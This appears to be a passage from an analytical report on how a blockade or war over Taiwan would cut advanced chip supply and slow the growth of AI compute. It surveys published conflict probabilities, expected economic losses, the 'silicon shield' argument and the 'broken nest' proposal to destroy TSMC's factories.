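Forecasters expect advanced chipmaking capacity to shift away from Taiwan slowly. BCG and SIA projected in 2024 that the United States would have 28% of capacity below 10 nanometres by 2032 and Taiwan 47%. The market researcher TrendForce, cited in SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025), expects the United States to have 28% of advanced capacity by 2030 and Taiwan about 55%.

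### Fabs that are cut off, idle or destroyed

How long a shortage lasts depends on the condition of Taiwan's fabs. If they are undamaged and still running but ships cannot leave, finished chips pile up and can reach customers soon after the blockade ends. The fabs could not keep running for long, however, without imported fuel and materials.

Idle fabs take longer to recover because they have to restart, and their chips then have to pass through the remaining production steps. Epoch AI estimates that an AI processor die leaves the fab about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and is packaged about 8 weeks before. A production line that had emptied would therefore deliver no finished chips for about four months after making its first new dies.

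Fabs are easily disrupted. A one-hour power cut at a Taiwanese memory fab in December 2020 affected 10% of the world's supply of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, according to Varas and colleagues. After Japan's 2011 earthquake and tsunami, several fabs stayed shut for months.

Destroyed fabs would take years to replace. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, says a new one takes two to three years to build. Varas and colleagues estimated that replacing all of Taiwan's foundries after a permanent loss would take at least three years and $350 billion, more than six times the $52 billion to $56 billion that TSMC plans to invest in 2026. That estimate dates from 2021, and the cost is probably higher now because Taiwan has added capacity since. Martin and colleagues estimated that replacement would take the United States and its allies two to five years, and said even that range relied on optimistic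 assumptions about equipment, permits and workers.

War could destroy fabs even if neither side aimed at them. Bloomberg Economics notes that many military targets are close to Taiwan's industrial centres and cyberattacks could cut off water and power. Engineers might also stay away or flee. Their knowledge is harder to replace than the buildings, so the lower estimates of replacement time probably assume that many engineers could work elsewhere.

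### What the closure of the Strait of Hormuz shows

The Iran war interrupted some supplies that Taiwan's fabs need, even without a blockade of Taiwan. After shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped at the end of February 2026, the world lost about 20% of its liquefied natural gas supply, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose about 70%. Taiwan generates 30 to 40% of its electricity from gas.

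Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) argued that chip production would probably continue because chipmakers could afford to outbid other buyers. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. At about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, that cost just under $3 billion, or about 3% of revenue. TSMC's operating profit is more than half of its revenue, and Nvidia's margins are also large, so the two could easily absorb a doubling of power prices. Epoch AI thought prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs.

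A similar argument applies to helium, which fabs use to cool wafers. The Persian Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium, and chipmaking uses about 24% of it by one estimate. Without the Gulf's share, the remaining two-thirds would still be more than enough for every fab if other users went without. The author said he was no expert on energy or helium, and warned that a much wider war could change the result.

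TSMC's results fit the prediction so far. Focus Taiwan reported that the company's sales rose 12.1% to $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and that its 3- and 5-nanometre lines were running at full capacity.

A blockade of Taiwan would be different, because ships could not deliver gas, whatever the buyer paid. TSMC's profits would help only to the extent that its suppliers could get through, as some might under a quarantine. Taiwan's government could give the fabs priority for the remaining electricity, but the finished chips would still have to leave the island.

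### How far AI computing would fall behind

A simple example shows what the loss of new chips would do to the world's AI compute. Suppose the installed stock is 1 and would normally grow 2.5-fold in a year, which means adding 1.5. If a blockade removes 90% of the new supply for that year, the stock grows by only 0.15:

Stock after a year = 1 + (1 − 0.90) × (2.5 − 1) = 1.15

The stock would normally have reached 1.15 in less than two months, so after a year it is about ten months behind. It is also 54% smaller than it would have been.

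Both inputs are illustrative. The growth rate comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in autumn 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The installed stock would eventually grow at the same rate as this new supply, but it has probably grown somewhat faster in recent years because of the 2023 surge. Faster growth hardly changes the delay, which is still just under ten months if the stock grows fourfold a year, although the stock then ends up about two-thirds below trend.

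The 90% is close to TSMC's share of advanced wafers. The loss could be larger if almost all advanced packaging stopped, or smaller if some chips got out. The delay in months for different assumptions, all with 2.5-fold growth, is:

| Length of disruption | 60% of new supply lost | 75% lost | 90% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 6 months | 3.3 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| 12 months | 5.8 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
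| 24 months | 9.2 | 13.0 | 18.5 |

How much chipmakers can produce after a blockade matters as much as how long it lasts. If a one-year blockade causes a 90% loss and chipmakers then immediately produce everything they had planned for the second year, the stock is only about three months behind by the end of that year. If they can produce only what they had planned for the first year, because nobody expanded the fabs during the blockade, it is about 11 months behind. Destroyed fabs would make the delay much longer.

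The example treats all lost chips as lost computing power, which is reasonable while chips are the scarce input. Wei said in January 2026 that his customers' customers had arranged their power supply years earlier and were waiting for TSMC's silicon. The example does not account for differences in computing power between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of the Google-designed AI chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose only about 65%. Factories outside Taiwan that could make only older designs would add less computing power per chip.

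### What a delay in compute means for AI timelines

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, often the ability to do most human work. A ten-month delay in compute would not necessarily push the forecast dates back by ten months.

Existing chips would keep running, since owners would have little reason to switch them off even if electricity became several times more expensive. Electricity for an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, costs about $1,000 a year, while renting one out earns over $15,000, according to Epoch AI. AI companies could also move chips from serving customers to research, and researchers would continue to find algorithms that need less computing power. AI progress would therefore be delayed less than growth in computing power. But researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a long shortage would probably slow that work too.

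The financial effects of a blockade or war could reduce AI compute more than the physical loss of chips. In the AI slump that Bloomberg Economics warns of, companies might cancel data centres and chip orders, and AI compute could stay below trend long after shipping resumed. But governments could pay for more AI development during a war.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on an online forum, argues that AI forecasters are wrong to leave out a war over Taiwan. China's leaders have wanted to control Taiwan since long before modern AI, and could act before the Chinese or American government takes very powerful AI seriously. Forecasters usually imagine a conflict as a result of the AI race, such as a Chinese blockade in response to an American lead. The essay recommends that forecasters state when they have excluded a war, and separately estimate how fast AI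 would advance during one.

The usual reply is that powerful AI may arrive too soon for this to matter much. According to the essay, readers who are confident of very powerful AI before 2030 should give its argument less weight. The chance of a war grows with the length of the forecast. If it were 2% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would be about 4% over two years and 18% over ten. Accounting for a war would therefore change a forecast for 2028 slightly and one for 2036 substantially. Asking forecasters to state the assumption is reasonable in both cases, because doing so takes only one sentence.

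### Whether the United States or China would lose more

The United States would almost certainly lose more computing power than China in absolute terms. Its companies buy most of their AI chips from designers that depend on TSMC, and it has far more AI data centres to fill. China makes more of its own AI chips, and Bloomberg Economics notes that Huawei's self-sufficient supply chain would give China some protection.

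But China starts from a much smaller base. Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. China also buys chips that TSMC makes for American designers. According to the forum essay, the United States would probably stop those sales in a war and crack down on smuggling.

An invented example shows how the American lead in AI compute could shrink but remain large. Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and would add 15 in a year, while China has 1 and would add 1, half from its own factories and half from Taiwan. Without a blockade, the United States ends the year with 12.5 times as much compute as China. If a blockade eliminates 90% of the American additions and all of China's supply from Taiwan, the totals are 11.5 and 1.5, and the ratio falls to 7.7. If Chinese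 factories had supplied almost none of China's additions, the ratio would fall only to about 11.5.

Over several years, the result would depend on who could build fabs and packaging plants faster. In the OECD data, the United States has 0.62 million wafers a month of new logic capacity below 20 nanometres planned or under construction, compared with 0.52 million for China, South Korea and the other leading economies apart from Taiwan combined. Much of this capacity cannot make the best AI chips, however. Martin and colleagues also thought China could probably build factories faster, though they had not studied whether it could copy Western chipmaking equipment.

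China would gain little by capturing the fabs if TSMC's engineers refused to work or had left. It could gain more from a settlement. According to the essay, China might use a blockade to bargain for access to TSMC's production or looser American export controls, which would give it more computing power than its own factories could supply.

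## How likely a disruption is, and whether its cost deters one

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a year-long blockade would cost the world 5.3% of GDP. To decide how much to spend on avoiding that loss, a government also needs to know how likely a blockade is. Published probabilities range from about 1% to 70%, partly because they cover different events and periods.

### Probabilities for a quarantine, a blockade and an invasion

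A complete forecast states an outcome, a likelihood and a timeframe, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*. Forecasts expressed in words rather than numbers are harder to compare. The Stimson Center's *Top Ten Global Risks* left Taiwan off its list for 2026, while McKinney and Harris (2024), in *Deterrence Gap*, called the likelihood of a Chinese attack within a decade high unless Taiwan and the United States act urgently. Both could be right, because they cover different periods.

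On the forecasting site Metaculus, volunteers submit probabilities for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and, separately, for a blockade. In the invasion question, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), an invasion counts only if China sends at least 1,000 troops to bring the main island under its rule. The blockade question is *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (Metaculus, 2023).

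Polymarket's betting market *Will China blockade Taiwan by in 2026?* has a much lower threshold. It pays out if China uses force or threats to stop normal foreign commercial traffic at the main island's ports or airports for 24 hours. Inspecting a single ship does not count, but a quarantine that kept turning ships away might count.

The research firm Continuum Economics gives separate odds for a quarantine, while the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) combines an invasion, a blockade and an attack in one question. The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes prices from Manifold, a play-money betting site.

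| Event | Source | Date of forecast | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary coast guard quarantine | Continuum Economics | 2026 | Apparently end of 2027 | 10–20% |
| Blockade of at least 24 hours | Polymarket | June 2026 | End of 2026 | 7% |
| Full-scale blockade | Metaculus | January 2025, same in November | Before 2030 | 40% |
| Invasion or full blockade | Continuum Economics | 2026 | During 2027 | 10% |
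| Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island | RAND Forecasting Initiative | December 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 1% |
| Full-scale invasion | casens, on Metaculus | November 2025 | Before 2028 | 10% |
| Invasion | Manifold, in *Taiwan war timelines* | 2025 or early 2026 | End of 2027 | 22% |
| Invasion | Manifold, in *Taiwan war timelines* | 2025 or early 2026 | Before 2030 | 37% |

Forecasts with different deadlines are easier to compare as yearly probabilities. If the risk is the same every year:

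Yearly probability = 1 − (1 − probability by the deadline)^(1 ÷ years to the deadline)

The 40% probability of a blockade covers about four years, or 12% a year. The Metaculus forecast for an invasion is equivalent to about 5% a year, and the RAND forecast to 2%. During 2025, Metaculus forecasters raised their probability of a blockade before 2035 from 60% to 70%, and the 70% also implies about 12% a year.

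Some of the gap between 2% and 12% may come from timing. The RAND question covered only the first half of 2026, and the risk could be higher later in the decade. Polymarket's 7% for about half a year also implies roughly 12% a year, but traders had exchanged only $22,619 on that question. Few people will tie up money for months to earn a few per cent by betting against an unlikely event, so small markets like this one probably overstate low risks. The essay's author thought Manifold's 22% was a bit high too.

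### Why readiness by 2027 is not a decision to attack

US officials have believed for years that Xi Jinping, China's leader, ordered his armed forces to be capable of taking Taiwan by 2027, the centenary of the People's Liberation Army. China has never publicly confirmed the order. Even if the armed forces met the deadline, Xi would have to decide that an attack was likely to succeed and worth the cost, and that he could not get Taiwan without one. US intelligence agencies said in March 2026 that China did not then plan to invade in 2027 and preferred to gain control without force.

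On 1 October 2026 Reuters reported, in a story that ran as The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan as unlikely before 2028* (2026), that US officials think an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. Its anonymous sources gave two main reasons:

- Xi's anti-corruption campaign has delayed military preparations. The Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, has gone from seven members to two active ones, including Xi.
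- China's government wants to see the result of Taiwan's election in January 2028. Some Chinese officials hope it will produce a government more open to Chinese control.

One official added that China had learned from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that an invasion must succeed quickly, but still lacked much of what it would need. In a March comment collected in Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?*, the analyst Amanda Hsiao similarly said the purges had effectively ruled out an invasion for at least two years.

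According to the sources, the risk will probably rise in 2028 if the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which stresses Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term in a row, and especially if President Lai Ching-te stays in office. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, writes that this result has become more likely. In local elections on 28 November, the DPP won 10 of the 22 top posts, up from five in 2022, but did not win Taipei.

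Michael DeSombre, the US assistant secretary of state for East Asia, argued in October that investors had given too much weight to the 2027 order and were overpricing the risk of a conflict. Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026) reported that he called Xi a "rational actor" who would not attack if the consequences were severe. DeSombre was defending his own government's deterrence policy, so his confidence is weaker evidence than the specific military problems the Reuters sources described.

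Those problems mostly concern an invasion, the hardest operation China could attempt. A coast guard quarantine needs far fewer forces, and the delays might not prevent one.

### Multiplying probability by cost

The usual way to combine a probability with a cost is to multiply them:

Expected yearly loss = yearly probability × cost if it happens

Bloomberg's estimated loss from a year-long blockade, 5.3% of world GDP, is about $5.85 trillion. If the chance of such a blockade were 2% a year, a figure used here only for illustration, the expected loss would be 0.02 × $5.85 trillion, or about $117 billion a year. This is a long-run average over 49 years with no loss and one with a loss of almost $6 trillion.

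| Yearly chance of a year-long blockade | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | $29 billion |
| 1% | $59 billion |
| 2% | $117 billion |
| 5% | $293 billion |
| 12% | $702 billion |

The probability and the cost must refer to the same event. Putting Metaculus's 12% into this formula would probably give far too high a figure, because many of the blockades its forecasters have in mind would end well within a year. For example, the 12% might consist of a 2% chance of a year-long blockade and a 10% chance of a short one that costs 0.2% of world GDP, which is Bloomberg's estimate for heightened tensions. The expected loss would then be $139 billion, with only $22 billion of it from short blockades. The rest would depend on the chance of a long blockade, which none of the forecasts in the table gives separately.

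Building chip factories outside Taiwan would prevent only part of the loss, because they could replace some of the missing chips but would not stop a tariff war. If they cut the cost of a blockade by a quarter, they would be worth about $29 billion a year at a 2% annual risk, and would pay off only if they cost less than that. The benefit to any one country is smaller. The United States would lose 3.2% of its roughly $30 trillion GDP, an expected loss of about $19 billion a year at the same risk, so cutting that loss by a quarter would save it less than $5 billion a year.

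A government might reasonably pay more than this to avoid a disaster, as people do when they insure a house. The factories would also help after an earthquake in Taiwan. But the calculation assumes that moving production would not change the chance of a blockade, and many people think Taiwan's chip industry helps prevent an attack.

### The silicon shield

According to the "silicon shield" argument, dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island because China would damage its own industry by attacking, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend Taiwan.

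*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that TSMC's foreign suppliers protect Taiwan more than TSMC itself does. To make advanced chips, TSMC needs Japanese chemicals, American design software, and extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. An invader can pump oil from a captured field, but it could not keep a captured chip factory at the leading edge without foreign suppliers. If TSMC could make advanced chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a reason to seize its factories.

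This is a good reason to doubt that China would invade to get Taiwan's chip factories, but a weaker reason to think it would not invade at all, because its leaders want Taiwan for other reasons and may accept the economic loss. Russia invaded Ukraine despite its trade with Europe, and then sold its energy elsewhere.

### What a conflict would cost China

*If China Attacks Taiwan* (Glaser, Greitens and colleagues, 2025), a study for the German Marshall Fund, a US research institute, examines what China itself would lose. Its economic chapter, by Logan Wright and Charlie Vest of Rhodium Group, compares two scenarios. In the minor conflict, China quarantines Taiwan's main ports for several weeks, until American warships escort merchant ships through. In the major war, China invades, loses about 100,000 troops and withdraws after several months.

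Wright and Vest argue that cost is more likely to deter a minor conflict than an invasion. A government that has decided to invade has already accepted an economic catastrophe, while one that only wants to send a political signal will weigh the benefit against the cost. That cost would be high for China because it depends on foreign customers. Exports equal 20% of its GDP, twice the American share, and support about 13% of its jobs. Domestic demand could not easily replace lost exports, since the property market has collapsed and credit has grown about half as fast since 2017 as in the decade before.

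They call the result an "escalation dilemma". China has to look ready for a longer fight to put pressure on Taiwan, but it also has to convince its customers and investors that business will soon return to normal, or it will lose them.

The losses would build up unevenly. Investors would probably tolerate a lot of tension at first because they consider a full war very unlikely. If they came to think war was likely, tens of billions of dollars could leave China each week. Share prices might recover quickly after a settlement, but some companies would move production elsewhere permanently.

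A short quarantine might still work for China. Taiwan reportedly has less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, while companies elsewhere hold several weeks' worth of chips, so China could win a concession and end the quarantine before the rest of the world lost much. Wright and Vest doubt that other countries would agree on sanctions in that case. The trillion-dollar estimates are for a year-long blockade, so they are of little use in judging whether cost would deter a brief quarantine.

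The chapter's argument rests on the structure of China's economy, and Xi may see things differently. Glaser, the editor, warns that Xi could misjudge the costs or decide that doing nothing was more dangerous for him. Most of the losses Wright and Vest describe come from lost export markets and departing investors, and chips play a small part. If cost does deter China, its need for customers may therefore matter more than its reliance on TSMC.

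### Export controls, AI and the move to Arizona

China is trying to make more of its own chips, and American export controls already keep many of the best Taiwanese-made ones from reaching it. Both leave China with less to lose from a disruption. The political scientist Dale Copeland, whose work Pham and Scholten discuss, argues that trade discourages war only while leaders expect it to continue. If he is right, export controls make the chip trade less of a deterrent even before China has found replacements.

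AI may also give China a reason to attack the factories. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) point out that the American lead in AI depends on chips that come almost entirely from Taiwan. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, they might want to cut off its supply. A blockade would probably reduce the American lead in computing power without ending it, so China would be taking an enormous risk for a limited gain. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to matter most, and say it is debatable whether Xi believes human-level AI is close.

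Moving chip production to the United States could increase this danger before reducing it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not expect American factories to be able to do without Taiwan in any meaningful way before 2030. China could do more harm by acting before then than afterwards, when a blockade would do less to slow American AI and that motive would weaken.

The effect on America's commitment to Taiwan is harder to predict. A United States that makes its own chips has less reason to fight for the island, which worries many supporters of the silicon shield. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, cites a New York Times report that TSMC is now spending a quarter of a trillion dollars on ten American plants, and fears that the investment will instead pull the United States into a war with a nuclear power. Each new plant gives the United States another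 reason to protect the island as long as the Arizona plants still need engineers and packaging from Taiwan, but that reason largely disappears once they can run without them.

### The broken nest proposal

In *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed using the chip factories as a threat. They thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with connections in the navy had told them that China's armed forces aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. McKinney and Harris therefore wanted to convince China that a successful invasion would be ruinous, rather than that an invasion would fail.

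Under this proposal, Taiwan would announce that it would destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. To make the threat believable, the destruction might be triggered automatically once an invasion was confirmed. The United States and its allies would plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers, and Taiwan could also threaten chip factories on the mainland with missiles. The proposal cites Sweden, which made a similar threat about its iron ore mines to deter Nazi Germany.

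The threat to the factories was one part of a larger package that included sanctions, preparations for guerrilla resistance and a hint that Japan, South Korea and Australia might build nuclear weapons. McKinney and Harris said that none of these threats would be enough alone. They also wanted the United States to reassure China that it did not plan to support Taiwanese independence, so that China could put off unification without feeling it had lost Taiwan.

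The first problem with threatening to destroy the factories is that China might not believe the threat. Carrying it out after an invasion had begun would ruin the people who had to go on living in Taiwan, so China might expect their government to hold back. An automatic trigger would reduce that doubt but add the risk of a false alarm. Yadav and Reason, who studied the options for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, thought China would probably see the threat as weak. They added that demolition could damage Taiwanese morale, and that Taiwan might take American advice to destroy the factories as a sign that little help was coming. They considered quiet sabotage of key machines more believable.

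Chips also seem unlikely to determine Beijing's decision. Yadav and Reason expected the loss of the factories to do little to stop an invasion, given how much Taiwan matters to the Communist Party. McKinney and Harris could reply that they were threatening China with a long economic crisis as well as the loss of the factories, because only 6% of the chips used in China in 2020 were made there. But an invasion would interrupt the supply anyway, and captured factories would struggle without foreign suppliers. Threatening to destroy them adds to deterrence only if China expects to get them running again. And if China's aim were to slow American AI, destroying the factories would serve that aim.

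Taiwanese officials have preferred to stress that the factories would be useless to an invader. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said that even if China captured the "golden hen", it would get no golden eggs. Yadav and Reason interpret this as a preference for sabotage, but it fits Pham and Scholten's point about foreign suppliers equally well.

*Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, an American reply in The National Interest, argued that destroying TSMC would favour China because Taiwan needs advanced chips for its missiles. It recommended a chip embargo on China instead. The missile argument applies mainly to a long war, since new chips take months to make and Taiwan would at first fight with the weapons it already had. An embargo has a clearer advantage because governments can lift it after the war, while destroyed factories would take years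 to replace.

Demolishing the chip factories would cost Taiwan the most, but it would also hurt every country that buys Taiwanese chips, including the allies whose help Taiwan would need. McKinney and Harris accepted that the cost would be great but argued that a war between the United States and China would be far worse. Their comparison works only if the threat to demolish the factories prevents the invasion or keeps the United States out of the fighting, because otherwise Taiwan and its allies would suffer both the war and the loss of the factories.
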